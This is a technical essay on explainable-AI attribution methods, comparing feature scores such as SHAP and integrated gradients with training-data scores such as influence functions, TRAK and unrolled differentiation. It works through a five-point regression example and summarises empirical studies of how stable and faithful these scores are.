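Datamodels regress a model's output on the presence or absence of each training observation, and LIME does the same with the words of a document. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025; earlier version titled *Building Bridges, Not Walls*) lists many such pairs and argues that the two families differ mainly in perspective. Much of the arithmetic is the same, but a typical feature score compares one model's predictions for different inputs, while a typical observation score compares different models' predictions for one input.

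### The shared machinery

| Operation | Applied to features | Applied to training observations |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one element | Occlusion | Leave-one-out |
| Average contributions over subsets | SHAP | Data Shapley |
| Fit a linear model to many removals | LIME | Datamodels |
| Add up gradients along a path | Integrated gradients | TracIn |

Occlusion covers part of an image with a grey square and records the change in the prediction. In a table of numbers, an analyst can replace a value with the column's mean instead. In the five-point example, replacing the input 10 with the mean of 4 lowers the prediction from 5.4 to 3.0. The difference, 2.4, is also the SHAP value.

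Integrated gradients moves the input in a straight line from a baseline to the target point, multiplies the slope of the prediction at each step by the distance moved, and adds up the results. From 4 to 10, the distance is 6 and the slope is always 0.4, which again gives 2.4. TracIn follows the parameters through training. Each training step changes the loss at the target point, and TracIn uses each observation's gradient to estimate that observation's share of the change. Zhang and colleagues trace both methods to the fundamental theorem of calculus, by which small changes along a path add up to the total change.

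The path in integrated gradients ends at the target point, but training can continue after the model has stopped changing, so the observations' scores depend on when training stops. At the fitted line, the observations' gradients add up to zero without being zero themselves. Suppose an analyst applies TracIn's scoring method to the prediction at x = 10, using gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.01. Every further pass through the data subtracts 0.16 from the score of the observation at x = 10 and adds 0.16 to the score of the one at x = 4, although the line doesn't move.

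Leave-one-out gives duplicate observations identical scores. This seems right, and the symmetry axiom behind data Shapley values requires it, but Zhang and colleagues list it as a limitation, which path tracing can avoid.

### What changes and what stays fixed

Among the gradient methods in the table, integrated gradients uses the derivative of the prediction with respect to the input, which is 0.4 in the example, while TracIn and influence functions use derivatives with respect to the parameters, here the intercept and the slope. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the families compute gradients for different purposes.

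Removing a feature also differs from removing an observation, because a trained model needs a value for every feature. An analyst can remove a feature only by substituting another value, and the score depends on the substitute. Replacing the input 10 with 0, for example, lowers the prediction by 4.0 instead of 2.4. Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, found that the substitute also affects tests of feature scores. Using a model that predicts sepsis from intensive-care records, they replaced ten features at a time and measured the correlation between the change in output and the sum of those features' scores. For DeepLIFT, a method for neural networks, the correlation was 0.84 with zeros as substitutes and 0.54 with averages.

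Deleting an observation needs no substitute, because a training set can simply have one row fewer, but it does need a new model.

There are exceptions in both families.

| | Scores features | Scores observations |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the same model | SHAP, LIME, occlusion, permutation importance | Kernel surrogate scores |
| Refits the model | Importance by refitting | Leave-one-out, data Shapley, datamodels |

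Without x, least squares predicts the mean outcome of 3 everywhere, and the average loss rises from 0.4 to 2. Importance by refitting is therefore a ratio of 5, compared with 11 for permutation importance, which scrambles x but keeps the original fitted line. The ROAR (remove and retrain) test checks feature scores by deleting the highest-scoring features and retraining the model. *TREX* (2020) adapts the test to observations, deleting the most helpful ones in steps of 10%. By contrast, the kernel surrogate of Ghidini and colleagues scores observations without changing the black box.

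A method can score either features or observations, with or without refitting the model. This supports Zhang and colleagues' view that techniques can move between the families. But SHAP and leave-one-out, two of the best-known methods, differ in both respects, so neither score can replace the other.

### One prediction, scored both ways

The SHAP value of 2.4 at x = 10 would be the same if a thousand observations supported the slope of 0.4. Here the slope depends heavily on a single observation, but the SHAP value doesn't reflect that. If we delete that observation and refit, the slope rises to 1 and the SHAP value rises to 6, with the same five inputs as background data.

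The prediction is the sum of the average prediction and the SHAP value of x, so every leave-one-out effect on the prediction splits into an effect on the average and an effect on the SHAP value.

| Deleted observation | SHAP value after refitting | Effect on average prediction | Effect on SHAP value | Leave-one-out effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 1 | 1.94 | −0.26 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| x = 2 | 2.33 | −0.06 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
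| x = 3 | 2.46 | 0.10 | −0.06 | 0.04 |
| x = 4 | 2.40 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| x = 10 | 6.00 | −1.00 | −3.60 | −4.60 |

At x = 10, the observation at x = 4 affects the prediction more than the observation at x = 1 does, but it does not affect the credit that x receives. The observation at x = 1 changes that credit by 0.46, but its effect on the average offsets more than half of that change.

The split depends on the background data. If the analyst removes the observation at x = 10 from the background as well, the mean input falls to 2.5 and the new SHAP value is 7.5. The leave-one-out effect is still −4.6, but it now consists of +0.5 through the average and −5.1 through the SHAP value.

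*Towards Understanding the Influence of Training Samples on Explanations* (2024) generalises this calculation to score training observations by their influence on an explanation. Its algorithm averages that influence over subsets of the training data, as data Shapley does, instead of deleting one observation from the full dataset. To avoid training a model to completion for every subset, it recalculates the explanation during training, as observations enter one at a time.

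### Duplicated columns

The estate agent's table might list floor area twice, once in square metres and once in square feet. We can create the same duplication in the five-point example by copying x into a second column. Any two coefficients that add up to 0.4 then give the same predictions, but different pairs can give very different feature scores.

| Coefficients of the two copies | SHAP values at x = 10 | Loss after permuting each copy alone |
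|---|---|---|
| 0.4 and 0 | 2.4 and 0 | 4.4 and 0.4 |
| 0.2 and 0.2 | 1.2 and 1.2 | 1.4 and 1.4 |
| 1.4 and −1.0 | 8.4 and −6.0 | 49.4 and 25.4 |

These SHAP values are calculated as if the columns were independent. A version that accounts for their correlation gives each copy a SHAP value of 1.2 regardless of the coefficients, because each copy's value determines the other's.

The training procedure determines the coefficients. A very small ridge penalty leads to 0.2 and 0.2, which have the smallest sum of squares. A lasso penalty is the same for every split into two non-negative coefficients, so the result depends on how the software searches for a solution.

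Importance by refitting scores each copy of the feature zero, because deleting either one leaves the loss at 0.4. Only deleting both raises it to 2. The scores for duplicated observations are similar, since data Shapley divides their joint effect equally and leave-one-out shows almost none of it. But duplicating an observation moves the least-squares line because the observation counts twice, whereas duplicating a column does not change any prediction.

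In real data, two columns are more often closely correlated than identical, and their order of importance can change whenever someone retrains the model. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that a ranking then cannot have all three of these properties:

- Faithful: it matches the model it explains.
- Stable: it stays the same after retraining.
- Complete: it places one feature of every pair above the other.

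The proof starts with two equally good models that rely on the same two features in opposite orders. A ranking that is faithful to each model has to change from one model to the other, so it cannot be stable. Ranking the features as tied avoids the contradiction but leaves the ranking incomplete. Caraker and colleagues checked the proof in Lean, a language for computer-verified mathematics.

They also derive how unevenly different models divide the credit. In their idealised account of gradient boosting, the favoured feature receives 1/(1 − ρ²) times as much credit as the other, where ρ is the correlation between them. At a correlation of 0.9 this is about 5.3, although they add a correction to match the smaller ratios in real models. Random forests tend towards an equal split as the number of trees grows. Caraker and colleagues propose averaging SHAP values over at least 25 retrained models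 and reporting ties where the averages are too close to distinguish. These averages do not explain any one model, which matters if the bank or hospital uses only one.

The theorem does not apply to every procedure. Ridge regression, for example, has a single solution, so rerunning it on the same data cannot reverse a ranking, although changing the data can.

### How stable are feature rankings in practice?

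Stability studies vary either the training data or the random seed. Gan, Zikry and Allen (2025) varied the data in *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?*. They took a range of tabular datasets, drew 100 random training sets from each, applied 14 feature-scoring methods, and measured how much the top-ranked features overlapped. The rankings were often unstable, and notably less stable than the predictions. On one DNA-sequencing dataset, permutation importance with a random forest reached an average overlap above 0.9, where 1 means identical rankings, but every other method scored below 0.3.

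On most datasets, Gan and colleagues found no significant relationship between a method's accuracy and the stability of its rankings. Different methods also disagreed on the same data. Each new training set contains different observations, so the stability results measure how strongly feature scores depend on the observations, but they don't identify which observations the scores depend on.

*A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) compares SHAP rankings of 47 features across 190 pairs of random seeds. Which model has the most stable ranking depends on which part of the ranking is compared. Over all 47 features, a linear model was the most stable, with an average correlation of 0.92, compared with 0.76 to 0.79 for two tree ensembles. The trees' correlations were lower because many features had almost no importance and changed places at random.

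For the five most important features, the tree ensembles were the most stable. Their average Jaccard similarity (the number of features two sets share divided by the number in at least one of them) was 0.80 and 0.76. A neural network's was 0.38, about what two sets of five have when they share two or three features. The models' accuracies were within four percentage points of one another.

Feature rankings are sometimes stable. In *Interpretable Machine Learning for Football Performance Analysis* (2026), SHAP rankings for elite football had an average correlation across seeds of 0.99 for a random forest and 0.91 for a neural network. These correlations cover the full rankings, so they do not show whether the top features stayed the same.

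Explanations of single predictions can vary too. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) reports five runs of a sampling-based version of SHAP for a neural network. On two datasets, the feature that most often ranked first did so about 96% to 97% of the time. On a third, GMSC, the figure was only 70% or 80%, depending on the settings.

Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets and consider this an underestimate, because their survey had limited power to detect moderate instability. Across the studies, instability is common but varies too much between datasets for an analyst to assume that a ranking is stable or unstable. An analyst can check directly by retraining the model several times and comparing the top few features.

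### What each kind of score leaves out

A global feature score averages over observations, which can hide opposite effects. Suppose living on a higher floor raises the price of a flat in buildings with a lift and lowers it in buildings without one. The mean absolute SHAP value shows that the floor matters but not that its effect reverses. Averaging the signed values doesn't help, because positive and negative values cancel. In the five-point example, the signed SHAP values add up to zero. Averaging can also hide a subgroup for which a feature matters a great deal, as Lundberg and colleagues found with mortality data.

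Averages of observation scores have the same weakness. The observation at x = 10 has an average leave-one-out effect of −1.0 over the five training inputs, but it raises the predictions at x = 1 and x = 2 and lowers the other three.

Observation scores also do not show which property of an observation mattered. If an earlier sale raised the prediction for a flat, its score does not show whether this was because of the sold flat's size, its location or an unusually high price. Bacha and George (2025) make the same point about images in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, where an observation score may pick out a training image but not the part of it that mattered. They add that a feature map may highlight a zebra's stripes without showing where the model learned about stripes.

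### Scoring observations and features together

DFBETAS, from the 1970s, is the earliest method here that fills this gap. It gives each observation a separate score for each coefficient, so it can show, for example, that one sale changes the estimated value of floor area but not of age. In the SHAP calculation above, the effect on the SHAP value of x at x = 10 is six times the change in the slope, and DFBETAS is that change in the slope divided by the slope's standard error. Neural networks have no single coefficient for each input, so later methods had to score something else.

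Bhatt and colleagues combined observations and features differently, explaining a prediction by averaging the SHAP values of the target point's nearest neighbours, with closer neighbours counting more. On a census dataset, this reduced the average difference between explanations of similar inputs from 0.16 to 0.07. But the method selects neighbours by their inputs and keeps the model fixed, so it does not show which observations the model learned from.

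#### Parts of training images

Bacha and George start with ridge regression, where they split each observation weight into one part per feature. In their example, the outcome is the sum of two features, but only one training observation has a nonzero value for the second. If a target point, like that observation, has a nonzero value only for the second feature, its whole prediction comes from that observation's second feature.

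The same split works for the five-point line, but the parts depend partly on where the analyst puts zero. The observation at x = 10 has a weight of 0.92 in the prediction there, with −0.28 through the intercept and 1.20 through x. If we measure x from its mean instead, the two parts become 0.20 and 0.72, while the fitted line and the total weight stay the same.

For neural networks, Bacha and George score a training image by the similarity between its loss gradient and the test image's loss gradient. They then differentiate this score with respect to the training image's pixels to map which pixels the score is most sensitive to.

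To test the maps, they trained a small network on 90% of CIFAR-10's training images and selected helpful images from the remaining 10%. They kept only some of each selected image's pixels, replaced the rest with the dataset's average, and trained the network on the result for one step. The table shows the average change in loss on the test image, where a negative number is an improvement.

| Pixels kept | Chosen by the map | Chosen at random |
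|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.156 | −0.083 |
| 20% | −0.078 | 0.083 |
| 40% | −0.052 | 0.050 |
| 60% | −0.086 | −0.031 |
| 100% | −0.218 | −0.218 |

Keeping the map's pixels helped more than keeping random ones at every level up to 60%, and the differences were too large to be explained by chance. But keeping 20% of the pixels helped less than keeping 10%, so the maps do not simply rank pixels from most to least useful. The test also measures the effect of one additional training step on new images, not the effect of removing those pixels from the original training data.

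Another experiment shows a case that ordinary feature maps miss. Bacha and George put a red square in the corner of every training image of a sheep and trained a network to distinguish sheep from cows. The network learned to rely on the square and often classified sheep without one as cows. Grad-CAM, a standard feature map, highlighted the sheep in a misclassified test image but could not highlight the square, because that image had none. The gradient scores identified training images of sheep with the square, and the pixel maps highlighted the square. Someone looking through those images would probably have noticed the square without the maps, so the maps should be more useful for less obvious patterns.

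#### Coefficients for a language model's behaviour

*Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr, 2026) returns to a measure close to DFBETAS. It studies when a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, refuses a request. The features come from a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents another model's internal activity as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. A ridge regression on 75 of these features predicts how likely Llama is to begin its reply with "I can't".

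They then took one training step on each of 200 examples separately and estimated how it changed every coefficient. If X holds the features, y the refusal scores and b the coefficients, their formula rearranges to

Δb ≈ (X′X + λI)⁻¹ [ΔX′(y − Xb) + X′(Δy − ΔX b)]

Here ΔX and Δy are the changes the training step causes. The last bracket is the change in refusal that the changed features do not explain. DFBETAS deletes a row of the regression, whereas here the rows are separate test prompts and the training example changes all of them.

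One example, a refusal to write a story about murdering a warthog, raised the coefficient of a feature for violent scenes by 0.30 and that of a feature for descriptions of religious and ethnic groups by 0.53. Human reviewers removed examples whose main effects seemed to fall on unrelated features, and Habibi and colleagues retrained the model. The retrained model was 84.0% accurate in deciding when to refuse, compared with 79.5% after training on all 200 examples and 80.0% after automatic removal.

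Before additional training, the original model was 85.0% accurate but refused only 74% of harmful requests, compared with 96% after the reviewed training. The experiment used one random seed and did not include a comparison run with examples removed at random. The regression is also a weak description of the model, because it classified 69.6% of the mixed harmful and harmless prompts correctly, while always choosing the more common answer would have scored 68.0%.

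#### Influence on a concept

Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, score training examples by their effect on a concept instead of a particular answer. They represent the concept, such as "evil", as a direction in the model's internal activity. They then compute an ordinary influence function, but replace the gradient of the prediction or test loss with the gradient of the activity in that direction. They also group influential examples by sparse-autoencoder features to show what the examples have in common. For a question about revenge, ordinary influence functions gave high scores to groups about legal terms and tax relief, while Concept Influence gave them to groups about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime.

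Kowal and colleagues tested the scores on four fine-tuning datasets, each made up of half harmless examples and half flawed ones, such as bad medical advice or insecure code. They removed the highest-scoring examples, retrained the model and had another language model rate its answers for evil from 0 to 100. Concept Influence reduced the ratings more effectively than ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. Training on only the highest-scoring examples raised the ratings. For insecure code, the rating was about 1 after training on the full dataset and roughly ten times as high after training on the subset.

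A much simpler method, the vector filter, measures how strongly each training example activates the concept in the original model. It scored 1,000 examples in 57 seconds, while Concept Influence took 1,170. It also gave the best results on OASST1, a collection of real conversations. Training on all the data raised a measure of conversational ability from 38 to 67 and the evil rating from 0.5 to 2.3. Training on the 5% of examples that the vector filter ranked safest gave the same ability score and an evil rating of 0.8, though all three evil ratings are close to the bottom of a 100-point scale.

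The vector filter keeps the model fixed, so it measures how closely an example resembles the concept, not the effect of training on the example. This was enough on OASST1, but the filter sometimes failed to find the harmful examples in a dataset of incorrect solutions to maths problems, which do not look evil. The gradient-based methods were more reliable on that dataset.

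## Do influence scores predict retraining in neural networks?

Gradient-based scores are fast enough to rank training observations for a neural network, but networks break the assumptions behind the influence function:

- One best fit. Many sets of parameters give a network about the same loss, and its starting point affects which one it reaches.
- Training to the minimum. Engineers often stop early, to save computation or avoid overfitting, so the loss gradients do not sum to zero.
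- An invertible Hessian. If the loss is flat in some direction, the Hessian has no inverse. If it curves downwards, the formula no longer describes a minimum.
- A repeatable result. The starting parameters and the order of the data are random, so two runs on the same data produce different models.

Even the five-point regression breaks the first and third of these once its input column is duplicated.

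### The fragility result

Koh and Liang found that influence estimates matched retraining well for a small convolutional network (a type of image model) with 2,600 parameters. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, tested whether this holds for other networks. They deleted influential training observations one at a time, retrained, and correlated the actual changes in test loss with the estimates.

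The first experiment used a tiny network for classifying iris flowers, whose Hessian could be computed exactly. The rank correlation between influence scores and the effects of retraining was 0.97 with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, and 0.51 without it. The correlation also fell from 0.82 to 0.56 as the network's width increased from 8 to 50 units per layer.

The next table shows rank correlations for standard image classifiers, all trained with weight decay. MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits. Each correlation comes from one test image and the 40 training images with the largest estimated influence on it.

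| Network | MNIST, highest-loss image | MNIST, median-loss image | CIFAR-10, highest-loss image | CIFAR-10, median-loss image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.87 | 0.82 | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| VGG14 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.09 |

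The correlations generally fall as the networks get deeper. Each correlation is based on only 40 training images, so chance alone could move it by about 0.15, and small differences in the table are weak evidence. Weight decay did not always raise the correlation. On CIFAR-10, the correlation for the highest-loss image was higher without it for VGG13, VGG14 and ResNet18.

For ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training images, the correlations were below 0.15. But the retraining results were unreliable here too. When Basu and colleagues trained the original model for two more passes through the data without deleting any images, the loss on one test image changed by 0.68. Deleting one image in 1.2 million is unlikely to have an effect that can be distinguished from changes of this size.

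### What influence functions estimate in a network

To save time, Basu and colleagues had retrained from the finished parameters instead of starting again, and in a check of their own the choice made little difference. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, found that it could matter a great deal. They split the gap between influence estimates and retraining from scratch into five parts:

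- Warm-start gap: the influence function describes a change near the finished parameters, while retraining from scratch may end somewhere else.
- Proximity gap: to make the Hessian invertible, analysts add a damping term, which acts as a penalty on moving away from the finished parameters.
- Non-convergence gap: if training stopped early, retraining also changes the model by continuing to improve its fit to the other observations.
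- Linearisation error: the estimate follows a straight line, while the true response to a deletion is curved.
- Solver error: for large networks, software only approximates the product of the inverse Hessian and a gradient.

Early stopping can make a deletion appear to change a prediction in the wrong direction. In the five-point line example, suppose training stops at y = 0.5x, which predicts 5.0 at x = 10. If we delete the observation at x = 4 and then train to the minimum, the prediction rises to 5.15, so the deletion appears to have raised it. But training to the minimum on all five observations would have given 5.40. The extra training raised the prediction by 0.40, and the deletion lowered it by 0.25.

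Bae and colleagues therefore defined a target that leaves out the extra training, the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). Let θˢ be the finished parameters and k the deleted observation. The PBRF is the θ that minimises

(1/n) Σ Dᵢ(θ, θˢ) − (1/n) Lₖ(θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖²

The first term keeps the predictions for the training data close to what they were. Subtracting Lₖ removes the incentive to fit observation k, and the last term keeps the parameters from moving far. Dᵢ is the Bregman divergence, which measures how far the loss rises above its own tangent as the output moves from the old value, uˢ, to a new one, u:

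Dᵢ = Lᵢ(u) − Lᵢ(uˢ) − L′ᵢ(uˢ)(u − uˢ)

For squared loss, this is (u − uˢ)². Without observation k's term, θˢ would already be the minimum no matter how early training stopped, so only the deletion moves the parameters.

With λ = 0, the PBRF for the fully fitted five-point line is the same as case deletion. For the line whose training stopped at y = 0.5x, deleting the point at x = 4 lowers the prediction at x = 10 from 5.0 to 4.5. The change is now in the right direction but is twice the leave-one-out effect at the minimum.

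In networks, analysts usually replace the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton matrix:

G = (1/n) Σ Jᵢ′BᵢJᵢ

Jᵢ holds the derivatives of the outputs for observation i with respect to the parameters, and Bᵢ holds the second derivatives of the loss with respect to those outputs. G leaves out the second derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters. If the loss is convex in the outputs, G is positive semidefinite, so adding λI makes it invertible. The estimated parameter change after deleting observation k is (G + λI)⁻¹gₖ/n, a linear approximation to the PBRF.

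Bae and colleagues deleted 20 random training observations, one at a time, and compared the influence estimates with three other ways of computing the change in test loss. The table gives the rank correlations for MNIST.

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the finished parameters | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
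| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

Twenty deletions give only a rough estimate of the correlation, but the difference between the columns is large. Across all the tasks, the warm-start, proximity and non-convergence gaps were larger than the linearisation and solver errors. The non-convergence gap was the largest in a small language model that stopped training after ten passes. All five were small for logistic regression with a penalty.

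These results support the calculation but not its original interpretation. Bae and colleagues argue that the PBRF is enough for finding influential or mislabelled observations, which seems reasonable, since an analyst will check those by hand anyway. But finding out what a network would have predicted without a certain record in its training data requires the retrained model, and the table gives no reason to expect the PBRF to match it.

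Recent work has largely accepted this reinterpretation. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) describes the original influence functions as performing poorly in practice and presents the PBRF as a more realistic formulation. *Steering by Influence* (2026) uses the damped Gauss–Newton matrix for the same reason.

### The linear datamodeling score

Deleting one observation from a large dataset has a small effect, which the randomness of training can easily hide. Researchers now usually remove many observations at once. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, proposed a standard test, the linear datamodeling score (LDS):

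1. Draw random subsets of the training data. Park and colleagues used 100, each containing half the data.
2. Train several models on each subset, here five, and average their outputs for a target point.
3. Predict each average by adding up the scores of the observations in the subset.
4. Calculate the rank correlation between the predicted and actual averages, and average it over many target points.

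A score of 1 means that the order is perfect, but the sizes can still be wrong. For the five-point line, using the five subsets that each omit one observation, influence functions have an LDS of 1 for the prediction at x = 10, even though they underestimate the effect of the last observation by a factor of 12.5. For the prediction at x = 2, they put two observations in the wrong order, and the LDS is 0.9.

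Park and colleagues introduced the LDS together with TRAK, which treats a network as if it were a logistic regression. Near the finished parameters, a small parameter change alters the output by roughly the gradient times the change. The network therefore behaves like a linear model whose inputs are gradients. TRAK shortens each gradient to a few thousand numbers by multiplying it by a random matrix, and then scores observation i with a simplified version of Pregibon's deletion formula:

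score = φ′(Φ′Φ)⁻¹φᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

Here φ is the shortened gradient for the target point, φᵢ is the one for observation i, and Φ has one row for each training observation. The model gives observation i's correct class a probability of pᵢ, so 1 − pᵢ acts as a residual. TRAK averages the factors of this formula over several models trained on random subsets, and it sets small scores to zero on some tasks.

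The formula omits Pregibon's division by 1 − hᵢ. Park and colleagues restored it on a two-class version of CIFAR-10, and the LDS stayed at 0.499. Removing the inverse matrix instead reduced the LDS to 0.056. Leverage can still matter for a particular observation, as it does at x = 10. But a few high-leverage observations barely affect a rank correlation over random halves of a large dataset, so the correlation is a poor test of leverage's effect on individual observations.

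The next table compares TRAK with other methods on image classification and on QNLI, a task in which the language model BERT judges whether a sentence answers a question. Brackets show the number of trained models each method used.

| Data and model | TRAK | Datamodels | Influence functions | TracIn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-9 | 0.27 (20) | 0.20 (5,000) | 0.04 (1) | 0.06 (20) |
| QNLI, BERT | 0.42 (10) | 0.34 (20,000) | 0.11 (1) | 0.08 (1) |
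| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 0.19 (100) | 0.14 (30,000) | 0.04 (20) | 0.01 (1) |

With 100 models, TRAK scored 0.41 on CIFAR-10 and 0.59 on QNLI. Datamodels can score higher than TRAK, but only with even more training runs. The influence functions in this comparison used only the last layer of each network because the calculation failed or ran out of memory with more layers. Their scores in the table therefore understate what they can do.

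*Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) analyses the approximations mathematically for models with fewer parameters than observations. Pregibon's step adds almost no error. Treating the model as linear adds substantial error, but highly influential observations still stand out from uninfluential ones. Shortening the gradients too much can make even the influential ones hard to identify.

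Inverting the curvature matrix more accurately improves influence functions. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compares two earlier methods. Koh and Liang's random updates approach the exact answer but may need thousands of steps. EK-FAC, a compact approximation that treats each layer separately, is much faster but leaves an error that extra computation cannot remove.

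The random updates are slow because the loss curves far more in some directions than in others. Even for the five-point line, the curvature is about 71 times as large in one direction as in the other. With a step size small enough to be stable, 50 updates from zero recover only about half of the answer in the flatter direction. Wang and colleagues use EK-FAC to even out the curvature before running the updates, which reduces the number of steps to hundreds. They also found that the flat directions, which the updates reach last, are essential for good influence estimates.

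The ASTRA method had an LDS of around 0.5 in many settings, and averaging the scores of several models often raised it to 0.6. On a convolutional network, the averaged scores reached an LDS of 0.6, compared with 0.25 for influence functions using EK-FAC. This seems to conflict with the small solver errors that Bae and colleagues reported in 2022. A likely explanation is that the LDS averages away much of the randomness of retraining, which makes an inaccurate inverse easier to notice.

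### Following the training path

Another approach drops the assumption of a minimum and differentiates the training procedure itself. This is called unrolled differentiation. Suppose we reduce the weight of observation i slightly, and let rₜ be the rate at which the parameters at step t change in response. Each training step updates it:

rₜ₊₁ = (I − ηAₜ)rₜ + (η/B)gᵢ

Here η is the learning rate, B is the number of observations in that step's batch, and Aₜ is the batch's Hessian. The last term appears only when the batch includes observation i. Earlier effects persist, but the curvature of the loss gradually changes them. If every step uses all the data and the Hessian is constant, as for the five-point line, rₜ converges to A⁻¹gᵢ/n, the ordinary influence estimate for deleting observation i.

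The usual way to compute these derivatives is to work backwards from the end of training, which requires storing the parameters from every step. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, need only a few saved versions of the model, six in their experiments. Their method, SOURCE, divides training into segments and treats the gradients and curvature as stable within each. It also works for models trained on one dataset and then another. An influence function would treat the final parameters of such a model as the best fit to both datasets, although training on the second may have erased some of what the model learned from the first. SOURCE predicted the results of retraining better than earlier methods, especially for models with several training stages or incomplete training.

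*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) computes the derivative exactly. Most methods predict the average output of models trained with different random seeds, whereas MAGIC predicts how one particular model would have turned out if trained on different data with the same starting parameters and data order. Fixing these removes the variation that no attribution method could explain.

When Ilyas and Engstrom removed a random 1% of the training data, MAGIC had a linear datamodeling score (LDS) of 0.96 for ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, compared with about 0.25 for earlier methods. Its predicted losses were also close in size to the actual losses after retraining, which the LDS does not measure. The predictions became less accurate as they removed more data, up to 20%, because MAGIC's estimate is linear.

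These scores are not directly comparable with Park and colleagues' 0.27 for TRAK on the same network and data. Park and colleagues removed half the data and averaged over seeds, while Ilyas and Engstrom removed 1% and fixed the seed. Fixing the seed also puts TRAK at a disadvantage, since TRAK aims to predict average behaviour across seeds.

For each target point, MAGIC takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. One CIFAR-10 image takes about 15 minutes on one graphics processor, which is less than TRAK takes, but the time grows in proportion to the number of target points. MAGIC also requires the training result to change smoothly when the weights of observations change slightly. Many standard training procedures don't meet this requirement, and finding a version that does can take work. Ilyas and Engstrom's simplest fix is to start the calculation after a few hundred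 training steps, but the calculation then misses the influence of data seen before that point.

### Predicting the spread of outputs

Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, deal with randomness by treating each training run as a draw from a distribution of possible models, rather than by fixing the seed. They define an observation's distributional influence as the difference between the output distributions of models trained with and without it. The difference can be a change in the mean, a change in the variance, or the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other.

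In a small regression with one input, removing the observation with the largest Wasserstein distance changed the mean prediction only modestly but made the predictions vary much more from run to run. A different observation had the largest effect on the mean. Mlodozeniec and colleagues also used influence functions to choose MNIST images whose removal should reduce the variance of an output, and retraining confirmed that it did.

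The LDS compares averages over runs, so it would miss such effects. Mlodozeniec and colleagues propose versions of the LDS for other features of the distribution. They also reinterpret the failures in leave-one-out tests as noise. Suppose an output varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1, and deleting an observation shifts its mean by 0.01. The shift would reach twice its standard error only after about 80,000 runs with the observation and 80,000 without it. A low correlation based on a few runs is therefore weak evidence against the estimates.

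The same paper derives influence functions without assuming a convex loss. It tracks the parameters and the response rₜ together during training with random batches and a gradually falling learning rate. If the parameters approach a local minimum, the response approaches the influence function at that minimum, plus a component in directions where the loss is flat. The derivation therefore doesn't require a single best model. Each run has its own minimum and influence estimate, and adding each run's estimate to its trained model gives approximate samples of models trained without the observation.

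The proof requires, among other conditions, that training converges fast enough and that the deleted observation's gradient has no component in the flat directions. If the parameters approach a saddle point, which is a minimum in some directions and a maximum in others, Mlodozeniec and colleagues expect the response to grow without limit. In a regression predicting the strength of concrete, the correlation between influence functions and unrolled differentiation rose to about 0.9 late in training. The flat directions, which influence functions ignore, made almost no difference to the predictions.

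A second derivation models the trained parameters with a Boltzmann distribution, which gives more probability to parameters with lower loss. As the distribution concentrates on the lowest losses, shifting each model by its influence estimate gives the best approximation to the distribution after a small change in one observation's weight. Both derivations concern small changes in weight, so neither removes the error from using a linear estimate for a full deletion.

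### Errors in trajectory methods

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, measured where unrolled estimates go wrong. They removed one observation from one training step, continued the same run, and compared the actual change in loss with the estimate. This is a narrower test than deleting the observation from the whole dataset, because it may still appear in other steps.

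Of the ways to misdescribe the training, assuming the wrong optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into parameter updates, caused the largest error. Earlier formulas assume stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which moves the parameters by the learning rate times the gradient. Most modern networks are trained with AdamW, which keeps running averages of past gradients and scales the update for each parameter separately. Deng and colleagues derived a version of the estimate for AdamW. The table gives both versions' rank correlations with the actual changes at the highest and lowest learning rates they tried for each model.

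| Model and data | Highest rate, SGD formula | Highest rate, AdamW formula | Lowest rate, SGD formula | Lowest rate, AdamW formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron, MNIST | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| GPT-2, WikiText-2 | 0.37 | 0.73 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, Alpaca | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The AdamW formula was better in every case, but lowering the learning rate often helped more. Most of the remaining error came from the straight-line approximation. A higher learning rate makes each step larger, which increases the error at that step, and the errors accumulate until training ends. The estimates are therefore less accurate for observations seen earlier in training and at higher learning rates.

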